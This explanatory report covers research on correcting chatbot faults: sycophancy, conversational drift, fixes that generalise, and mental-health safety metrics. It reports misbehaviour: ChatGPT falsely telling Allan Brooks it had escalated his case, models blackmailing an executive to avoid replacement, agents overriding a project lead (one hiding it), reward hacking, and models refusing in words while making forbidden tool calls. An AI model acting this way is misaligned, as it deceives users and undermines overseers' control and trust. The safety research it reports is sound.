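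The results probably differ in part because the running total needed a new answer at every turn, while the planted mistakes answered the same question the model had to answer next, making them easier to copy. In seven smaller models, when a multiple-choice question followed ten copies of the same wrong answer, at least 75% of the models' errors matched that answer, compared with a third if the errors had been random. Models also made these errors on questions they could usually answer correctly.

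A model's supposed earlier reply can influence its answer more than the user's opinion does. On controversial claims, the three large models switched from their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own previous reply, and in 18% when it came from the user. Without either, they switched less than 5% of the time.

Neither study included a user who pointed out the mistake, so they measure the effect of the mistake but not of the correction. Their setups most resemble the case of the antidepressant user who doesn't know the advice is wrong and keeps asking follow-up questions.

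Developers can train models to resist this effect. Nam and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning that included planted mistakes. On tests that also contained planted mistakes, these models were 43% more accurate than models trained without planted mistakes. But they didn't reliably get better at fixing their own mistakes over several attempts.

### Giving way to the wrong correction

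Large chatbots often correct a factual error when someone gives them a second chance. In a study of seven models, four, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so every time, according to the University of Arizona's *Study*, a 2026 news release about the work. However, a model that changes its answer whenever a user objects will also abandon correct answers.

Suppose users object to 200 replies, and half of the objections are correct. A model that accepts 30% of objections, regardless of whether they are correct, will fix 30 wrong answers and spoil 30 good ones. If it accepts 80%, it will fix 80 and spoil 80. The total number of errors stays the same in both cases, so the model makes fewer errors only if it accepts correct objections more often than incorrect ones. For example, it should change its advice when a user objects that "the leaflet says to reduce the dose slowly", but not when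 a user objects that "my friend stopped at once and was fine".

The Arizona researchers also repeated false statements to the models, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed them in between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). If responses were independent, a model at the top of that range would have a 93% chance of affirming the statement at least once in 20 responses, compared with 1.6% at the bottom. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so a user who stopped after a correct reply might wrongly think the matter was settled.

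GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable of the seven models tested. The study's senior author, Marvin Slepian, argues that the same weakness has remained unfixed through three years of work, but none of the seven is a current model. Sarcastic replies also made some of DeepSeek-R1's results hard to interpret.

*Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) found the same weakness under longer pressure. In the test, a language model played a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns and adapted to each reply. The test covered four commercial systems and three versions of a small open model. All of them gave way more often as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely linked to giving way.

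When Huang could see a model's written reasoning, the reasoning often still contained the correct position even though the reply conceded the point. Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found consistent evidence inside 12 open models. The same small set of components signalled that a statement was false whether the model was judging the statement on its own or facing pressure to agree with it. In one small model, switching these components off raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy. Repeating the correct fact may therefore do little in such cases, because the model's internal activity already reflects it.

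The wording of a correction can also matter. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) gave a small Llama model an outside estimate that its answer to a maths problem had a 25% chance of being right. The model reported that figure when ordered to, but gave an average of 65% when simply asked how confident it was. Cataneo blames RLHF, but the evidence is thin because the study used only one model family. With a different wording, the result also reversed, and the pretrained version ignored the estimate while the RLHF version followed it.

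### Drift in long conversations

OpenAI told Gizmodo in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). The company made the statement after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him take his own life. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the difference must come from the longer context.

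Conversations about delusions are a hard test for a model because a user may return to the same belief over many turns. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) notes that emerging cases often involve grandiose beliefs, a conviction that the AI is sentient, or an intense attachment to it. Some of the people affected had no psychiatric history.

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested three ways to correct models partway through conversations with simulated users who expressed delusions: telling the model to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident in the delusion, and having it assess the conversation so far. After each correction, the models openly disagreed with the user, but once the simulated user resumed the original line of conversation, they drifted back to affirming the delusion within a few turns.

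The models criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that the models' own earlier approving replies outweighed the brief correction. That would fit the research on planted mistakes, but Luthra didn't test it, for example by removing those replies. The simulated user also kept pressing, which could explain the drift equally well. Most of the experiments used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and some samples were small.

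Past conversations can make a model more likely to agree with a user, even when the user isn't arguing with it. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Adding a memory profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to be overly affirming. The effect varied with the model and the kind of context. Even made-up conversations unrelated to the user made Llama 4 Scout 15% more likely to be overly affirming.

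Long conversations don't always make models less safe. In a comparison of five models talking to a user who showed signs of delusion, the safer ones became more cautious as the chat went on, according to an April 2026 report on Slashdot. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro the least safe. If earlier replies in the context make similar ones more likely, a cautious first reply should make later replies cautious too. A well-trained model may also become more cautious because it sees more signs of delusion.

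The testing method can also change the result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between tests through the chat interface and automated tests through the API, which programmers use to connect software to the model. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o but still showed substantial harmful behaviour. Conversations with almost the same overall score could also develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average can hide behaviour that worsens during a conversation.

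### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging a user named Allan Brooks in delusions of grandeur. It told him that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical security vulnerabilities on the internet. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, later analysed more than a million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

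When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it wrote that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

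These claims had no basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. After Brooks corrected the chatbot about the delusions, it agreed just as readily to his demand for a report. When he questioned its first false answer, it gave another.

Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team himself. After an automated message, the first reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He wrote back that his message was a serious report of psychological harm. The next reply gave general information about made-up answers and encouraged him to press thumbs-down on bad ones. He sent more detail and files of excerpts, but still saw no sign that anyone able to change the product had read them.

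Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe their abilities honestly. This could prevent the false promises, though it wouldn't stop a chatbot from encouraging delusions. The case covers only one user, and the transcripts can't show how much of ChatGPT's behaviour came from the length of the conversation. They also date from just after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

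### When a newer model takes over

Anthropic has tested whether a newer model can recover a conversation that an older one handled badly. Testers take a real conversation that a user shared through the feedback button, present the earlier replies to the new model as its own, and have it continue. Anthropic compares this to "steering a ship that's already moving" because the model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written.

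In December 2025 the company published results for conversations about suicide and self-harm, alongside two easier tests:

| Appropriate replies | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models look almost equally safe on single messages but differ clearly on the takeover test. Opus 4.5's result shows that a model can still reply safely after a bad conversation history. It scored higher on takeovers than on longer conversations, but the two tests used different conversations, so this doesn't mean that takeovers were easier for it.

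The results for sycophancy were much worse. When the models took over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but it still saw significant room for improvement. It thinks Haiku did better because its training had emphasised disagreeing with users. Haiku's disagreement sometimes felt excessive in testing, and Anthropic had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

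Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a later attempt to fix the problem. In conversations where people asked for personal advice, Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when they pushed back and 9% when they didn't. The company identified common kinds of pushback in conversations about relationships and trained new models on artificial conversations that included them. Another copy of Claude graded the replies.

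Anthropic then repeated the takeover test with conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because it had changed many other things between the two models.

Since May 2026, warning signs in earlier messages can affect ChatGPT's later safety decisions, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI shifts safety attention from single prompts to evolving context*. If a user mentions running out of tablets and, ten messages later, asks how bad the first week without them will be, ChatGPT could answer more carefully than it would if it considered only the last question.

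### Starting a new chat

Users can remove the earlier mistake by starting a new chat. With the invented figures from the start of this section, this would reduce the chance of "yes, stop today" from 29% to 2%. But asking exactly the same question only restores the original risk, as it did for the small agent that kept making the same failed call. A better first message would include the correct fact without quoting the bad reply, such as "My leaflet says to reduce this drug slowly. How do I arrange that with my doctor?" The user may also need to delete any memory notes from the old conversation.

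## Does a correction carry over to situations it was not trained on?

A correction can make a harmful behaviour rarer everywhere, only in situations like those in the training data, or only in the developer's own tests. Developers depend on some carry-over because no training set covers every situation.

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice about stopping medicines 5% of the time in every setting, and the developer trains it on 500 saved questions about antidepressants. With invented figures, the three outcomes might look like this:

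| Where the developer tests afterwards | Rarer everywhere | Rarer in similar situations | Rarer only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 saved questions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| New chat questions about other medicines | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5% |
| An agent that manages prescriptions by email | 0.3% | 5% | 5% |

The developer can't distinguish the outcomes using the saved questions. The new chat questions show whether the model has learned more than the saved questions, and the email agent tests show whether the correction carries over to a different kind of task. The developer has to keep both of these sets out of training and also run them before the correction, since the model may never have had the fault in those situations.

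### AI agents that resort to blackmail

The best-documented attempt to make a correction carry over began with a set of tests that Anthropic published in 2025. A model played Alex, an AI that handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex was told to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with another system, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers also removed gentler options by writing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive and the board could not be reached.

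Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Llama 4 Maverick, given the same prompt, never did. When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goal, no model misbehaved. The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to succeed, so these figures don't estimate how often models would attempt blackmail in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

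*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's models did this. The safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of tool use. The authors concluded that the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, treating the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI in science fiction might.

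Several findings support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training depended partly on the name. The researchers also trained a pretrained model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none specifically about blackmail, and then on ordinary chat examples. It misbehaved less than a model trained only on the chat examples. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning, which counts against the alternative explanation that the rewards caused it.

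None of this isolates the missing tool use as the cause. A more direct test added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based training tasks. The model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail-type tests, even though the tools were never useful and the users' requests stayed the same. Because both changes were made together, it isn't clear which helped.

### Good behaviour with and without reasons

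Anthropic's researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in the tests. They had Claude write about 10,000 examples in which an AI could use unethical means to reach its goal, and kept only those in which it didn't use them. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then gave extra instructions to the model that wrote the examples, telling it, for instance, to think carefully about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The new examples showed the same good behaviour but more often explained the ethical reasons for it. Training on the best set cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

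A reason can apply to more cases than an instruction. "Don't stop sertraline suddenly" covers one drug, but the reason for it, that the body needs time to adjust to a lower dose, also suggests what to say about venlafaxine, another antidepressant.

The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. In these examples, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. In one, the head of computer security for a power grid asked whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. Claude discussed the risks and declined to pick a threshold itself.

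| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice therefore had the same effect as about 28 times as much test-like text. However, the comparison doesn't prove that the reasons made the difference, because the extra instructions may have improved the examples in other ways. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Conversations about ethical dilemmas had little effect on their own.

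### A good score after training on the test

The two best models in the table had almost the same test score, but the one trained on advice did better on Anthropic's broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained it on test-like situations, its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like situations.

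A test is useful because it indicates how a model behaves in situations the developer can't check. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in each of 100 equally common kinds of situation, and the test covers one of them. Before training, the test result is 5%, which is accurate for all 100. If training removes the fault only from the tested kind, the test result falls to 0% while the overall rate is still 4.95%, and the developer can no longer use the test to detect the other 99% of the misbehavior.

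Kutasov and colleagues' point is more credible because they are criticizing their own company's earlier method. But Anthropic made the models, the training data and the tests, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its safety training works. Most of the experiments used its small and medium-sized models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail-type tests, but the authors acknowledge that this result applies only to those tests.

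Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, a project lead had overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment on another model. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them.

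Correcting blackmail had thus not stopped Claude models from overriding the people in charge, although overriding them openly is much less serious than blackmail. The rates are rough, since eight out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 22% to 61%. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produced failures, using Opus 4.5 as one of their main test models.

### Teaching principles through documents

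Anthropic also tried to change how a model expects an AI to behave before teaching it to chat. The researchers generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with more stories, and trained a pretrained model on them. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

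An outside group got less encouraging results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented setting in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the largest model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

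The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the most profitable ship was chosen instead of the one the charter required. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

Training also carried over only partly between rules. In another experiment, the later examples demonstrated five of the seven rules, and the model learned those five whether or not it had seen the charter documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two rules without demonstrating them.

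Baines and colleagues found that the documents had much less influence when reinforcement learning replaced the later examples. Their result may differ from Anthropic's because the two kinds of training rewarded different things. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which agreed with its documents, whereas the shipping task rewarded choices that suited both profit and the charter. Baines and colleagues also say that their methods may differ from those of leading companies. The documents probably help most when later training rewards behaviour that agrees with them, and neither study suggests that they can make up for training that rewards the wrong behaviour.

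### Refusing in chat but acting through tools

A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also found a gap between chats and agent tasks. The study looked at reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat at coding became misaligned in other ways too. Anthropic then gave them standard RLHF on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests.

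The Anthropic team had more success with a correction made during the coding training that caused the problem. It told the models that this kind of cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, and their broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The proposed explanation is that models are less likely to generalise from cheating to other bad behaviour when the cheating is permitted.

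Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models that nobody had trained to cheat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, they gave five open models matching requests in plain chat and with tools available. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law. A tool call counted as unsafe if, for example, it skipped a required approval or asked for protected patient data. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools.

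Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but this may be because it rarely used tools, not because it used them safely. It called a tool in response to only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so the difference in wording may explain part of the gap. A system prompt with explicit safety rules reduced the figure for Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%, but for Qwen3-14B only from 63% to 39%.

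A model can even refuse a request in words while carrying it out through tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it called tools to fetch and export the forbidden data. Even when the system prompt included safety instructions, the researchers counted 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made a forbidden call. Software that blocked such calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

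In the antidepressant example, a health agent might write "please don't stop suddenly" and also cancel the user's repeat prescription. A test that checks only the reply would mark this as safe.

### Faults that return with the right cue

A corrected model can also fail in an ordinary chat if the prompt resembles the data it learned the fault from. Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

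The authors suggest that such training changes both a model's general tendency and its response to particular cues. One way to write this is:

log-odds of a harmful reply = general tendency + effect of cues in the context

Suppose a correction reduces the share of harmful replies in ordinary chats to 0.01%, but a cue still multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by 200. With the cue, about 2% of replies will be harmful. A test of 800 ordinary replies would have a 92% chance of finding no harmful ones, while a test of 800 replies with the cue would find about 16.

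Researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misaligned more generally, then tried to repair it by training it on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the standard questions. When the researchers added a system prompt to format answers as Python code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt.

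The chat examples clearly helped, leaving few misaligned answers. Mixing the good and bad examples together left more. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in ordinary tests but reached 22.3% with the coding prompt.

Inoculation prompting had a related weakness in these experiments. Models behaved much better without the special prompt from training, but could misbehave when the prompt was used again, and sometimes when a new prompt shared only a few of its words. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, usually weakened this effect. Both are closer to Anthropic's method, which may be why that study got better results. Developers often don't know which examples taught a fault, so they may not know which cues to test.

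### What training leaves inside the model

Studies of models' internal activity help explain why faults can return. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-2 Medium, a small early model that continued some prompts with abuse. A neuron is a small component of the model that responds to a certain pattern and then makes some words more likely. The researchers found neurons that made insults and swear words more likely.

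Training with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, where 1 is the most toxic. The neurons that promote toxic text barely changed, but tiny changes elsewhere in the model altered the signals reaching them and made them less active. When the researchers made seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive, the score rose to 0.458. They concluded that training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

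A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), corrected part of this account after examining four models with up to 8 billion weights. Copying only the trained activity of the toxic neurons into each original model reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the improvement came from slight shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of them moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, so toxicity fell overall.

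Many slight shifts can add up to a large correction. If 4,000 neurons each lowered the log-odds of "yes, stop today" by 0.001, together they would lower it by 4, enough to reduce the answer's probability from 5% to 0.1%. A different context could shift many of those neurons back.

Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked". They infer this from how the change is spread out, and didn't measure how often ordinary prompts would undo it. Both studies looked at offensive language in fairly small models, so their findings may not apply to dangerous advice from a large chatbot. A developer also may not want to delete everything related to a harm, because a chatbot has to represent the idea of stopping a drug abruptly to warn against it.

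Partial evidence suggests that the same kind of suppression fails when models use tools. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. This activity was weaker with tools than without them in four of the five models, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13% of unsafe calls in one model and up to 90% in others, and mostly the model just stopped calling tools. Weaker refusal activity is therefore only part of the explanation.

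Some harmful behaviours that researchers deliberately implanted in models have survived later safety training.

### Small datasets that correct broadly

Other experiments show that a small number of examples can correct a model's behavior well beyond the subject they cover. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. After they trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

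The researchers found a likely reason inside the model, where bad training in several subjects had strengthened the same internal pattern. This pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. If a single pattern causes many kinds of bad behaviour, a small correction that weakens it can improve them all. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice may have worked in a similar way, by changing the general character of the model's behaviour, though nobody has tested this.

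The pattern could also give developers an early warning. It was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

Repairs may not always be this quick. The researchers created the fault with a short burst of training, so it may be easier to reverse than a habit learned throughout pretraining. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated examples were better at stopping the fault from spreading than at fixing it.

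## How well do correction loops work in practice?

A developer who learns that its chatbot sometimes answers "yes, stop today" can fix this in several ways, and the quickest usually leave the faulty weights unchanged. The speeds below are rough, except for the GPT-4o figure.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an older version | About a day for GPT-4o | Everyone who uses the product | The older version's own faults |
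| Change the system prompt | Hours | Conversations that include the prompt, but not other companies' apps | The same weights, which may produce the reply again in a long or unusual conversation |
| Add a filter | Hours or days | Questions and replies that the filter recognises | The same weights, and some harmless requests that the filter blocks |
| Retrain the model | Usually weeks or months | Everyone who moves to the new version | The fault in situations unlike the training examples, and sometimes new faults |
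| Remove the feedback or knowledge behind the fault | Mostly still research | Replies that the developer can trace to it | Any cause that the search missed |

Developers often use a quick repair while they work on a slower one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and with the goblins. Restoring an earlier version works only if that version doesn't have the fault. It fixed GPT-4o's sudden flattery, but it wouldn't help with bad medical advice that every earlier version also gave.

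### Removing the feedback that taught a mistake

Retraining usually adds good examples but leaves misleading feedback in the data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying the misleading feedback and making the reward model unlearn it.

Suppose a chatbot tells people "you know your body best, so stop when it feels right". The method assumes that the reward model gives this reply a high score, though perhaps no rater ever saw it. The reward model represents every reply as a list of numbers, called features, and calculates the score from them. For each comparison in the training data, the method subtracts the rejected reply's features from the chosen reply's. The difference reflects what the rater rewarded, which might be warmth or brevity. The method then looks for a set of comparisons whose differences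 average out to the features of the harmful reply:

features of harmful reply = w₁ × difference₁ + w₂ × difference₂ + …

The weights w are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The harmful reply's score is then the same weighted average of the score gaps in those comparisons. If three comparisons have gaps of 2, 1 and 3 points and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful reply scores 1.9. A developer who reads the three comparisons might find that raters chose the more validating reply each time, in conversations about hobbies where validation did no harm.

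Many sets of comparisons could give the right average, and the method searches for the set closest to the harmful reply. Checking every set would take far too long, so the method starts with the nearest comparison and adds others until the average is right.

To repair the chatbot, the developer first trains the reward model to make those raters' choices less likely, the reverse of its normal training. The developer then uses the altered reward model to retrain the chatbot on the prompts it had answered badly, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to the other prompts close to what they were. Liu and colleagues report that this works better than ordinary RLHF.

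The method deals only with misleading feedback. Where feedback is missing, for example because no rater ever compared two replies about withdrawal, there may be nothing relevant to unlearn. The method also requires the bad replies to be identified first. In the experiments, public reward models did this using a cut-off that the researchers had set with human evaluations, so a harmful reply that those models rated highly would not have been corrected.

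### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

Early results from RLHF were mixed. InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

Some of the most detailed later figures from a developer are about responses to people in distress. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, after working with more than 170 mental health clinicians who wrote ideal answers and rated responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measures of the result. In these measures, a failure is any response that doesn't fully match the behaviour OpenAI wants.

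| Subject | Fall in failures in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in failures according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Passes in an automated test, August → October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians, who judged more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, found the smallest improvement. This is surprising because they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5 had already reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. The conversations and grading differed, so it's unclear from these figures why the clinicians found less improvement. The clinicians also agreed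 only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such a test tends to favour the next model. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. A test made only from the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second about 90%, even though neither is better overall.

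The two largest score increases were on new tests, which covered mental health and emotional reliance. Failures fell by a little under half on two self-harm tests that OpenAI was already using and that were also deliberately hard, from 12.6% to 6.7% on one and from 19.5% to 11.0% on the other. Some unrelated scores got slightly worse. On a test of short factual questions, for example, the share of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

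The figures for live use don't depend on hand-picked test cases, but the relevant messages are rare and so hard to find. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among a million messages, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 8% of the flagged messages would be real. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between catching real cases and avoiding false alarms. A detector may also miss the subtle cases, where the chatbot is perhaps most likely to respond badly.

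A 65% fall in failures still leaves 35 for every 100 there were before. OpenAI reported how much failures fell in live use but not the starting rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many people still received a poor response. The number could be large, because OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same share would be more than 1.5 million people.

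### Whether the gains lasted

Newer models have improved in some respects and worsened in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on all six tests of behaviour with users under 18, including those on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. It also did better on conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may intend harm.

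GPT-6 Luna, the smaller model that OpenAI began giving to free users on 8 October, did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, one of the faults the company had worked to correct a year earlier. It scored 0.734 on the under-18 test, while GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 0.927. The figures come from OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (roughly, "GPT-6 is free from today, with fewer refusals and longer answers"). The article also mentions lower scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content.

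If the scores are shares of acceptable responses, the failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. The test consists of hard cases, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations with teenagers. But the increase shows that a developer can correct a fault in one model and see it grow again in a later one, even with a test for that fault.

OpenAI also completes the correction loop by checking new models against some complaints about old ones. Its safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on performance in cases that users had flagged.

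### What outside testers found

Independent tests broadly support OpenAI's claim of progress on obvious crises. In August 2026 the research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models, the oldest from May 2024. Newer models from the leading companies responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the group anonymised information about real conversations, which made the simulations more realistic.

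Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates technology for families, found a similar gap the previous November. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's most detailed test examined ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The institute's October report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, concludes that ChatGPT is an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18.

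Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis hotline or other professional help. The testers gave these prompts to accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or general medical help | 77% | 74% |
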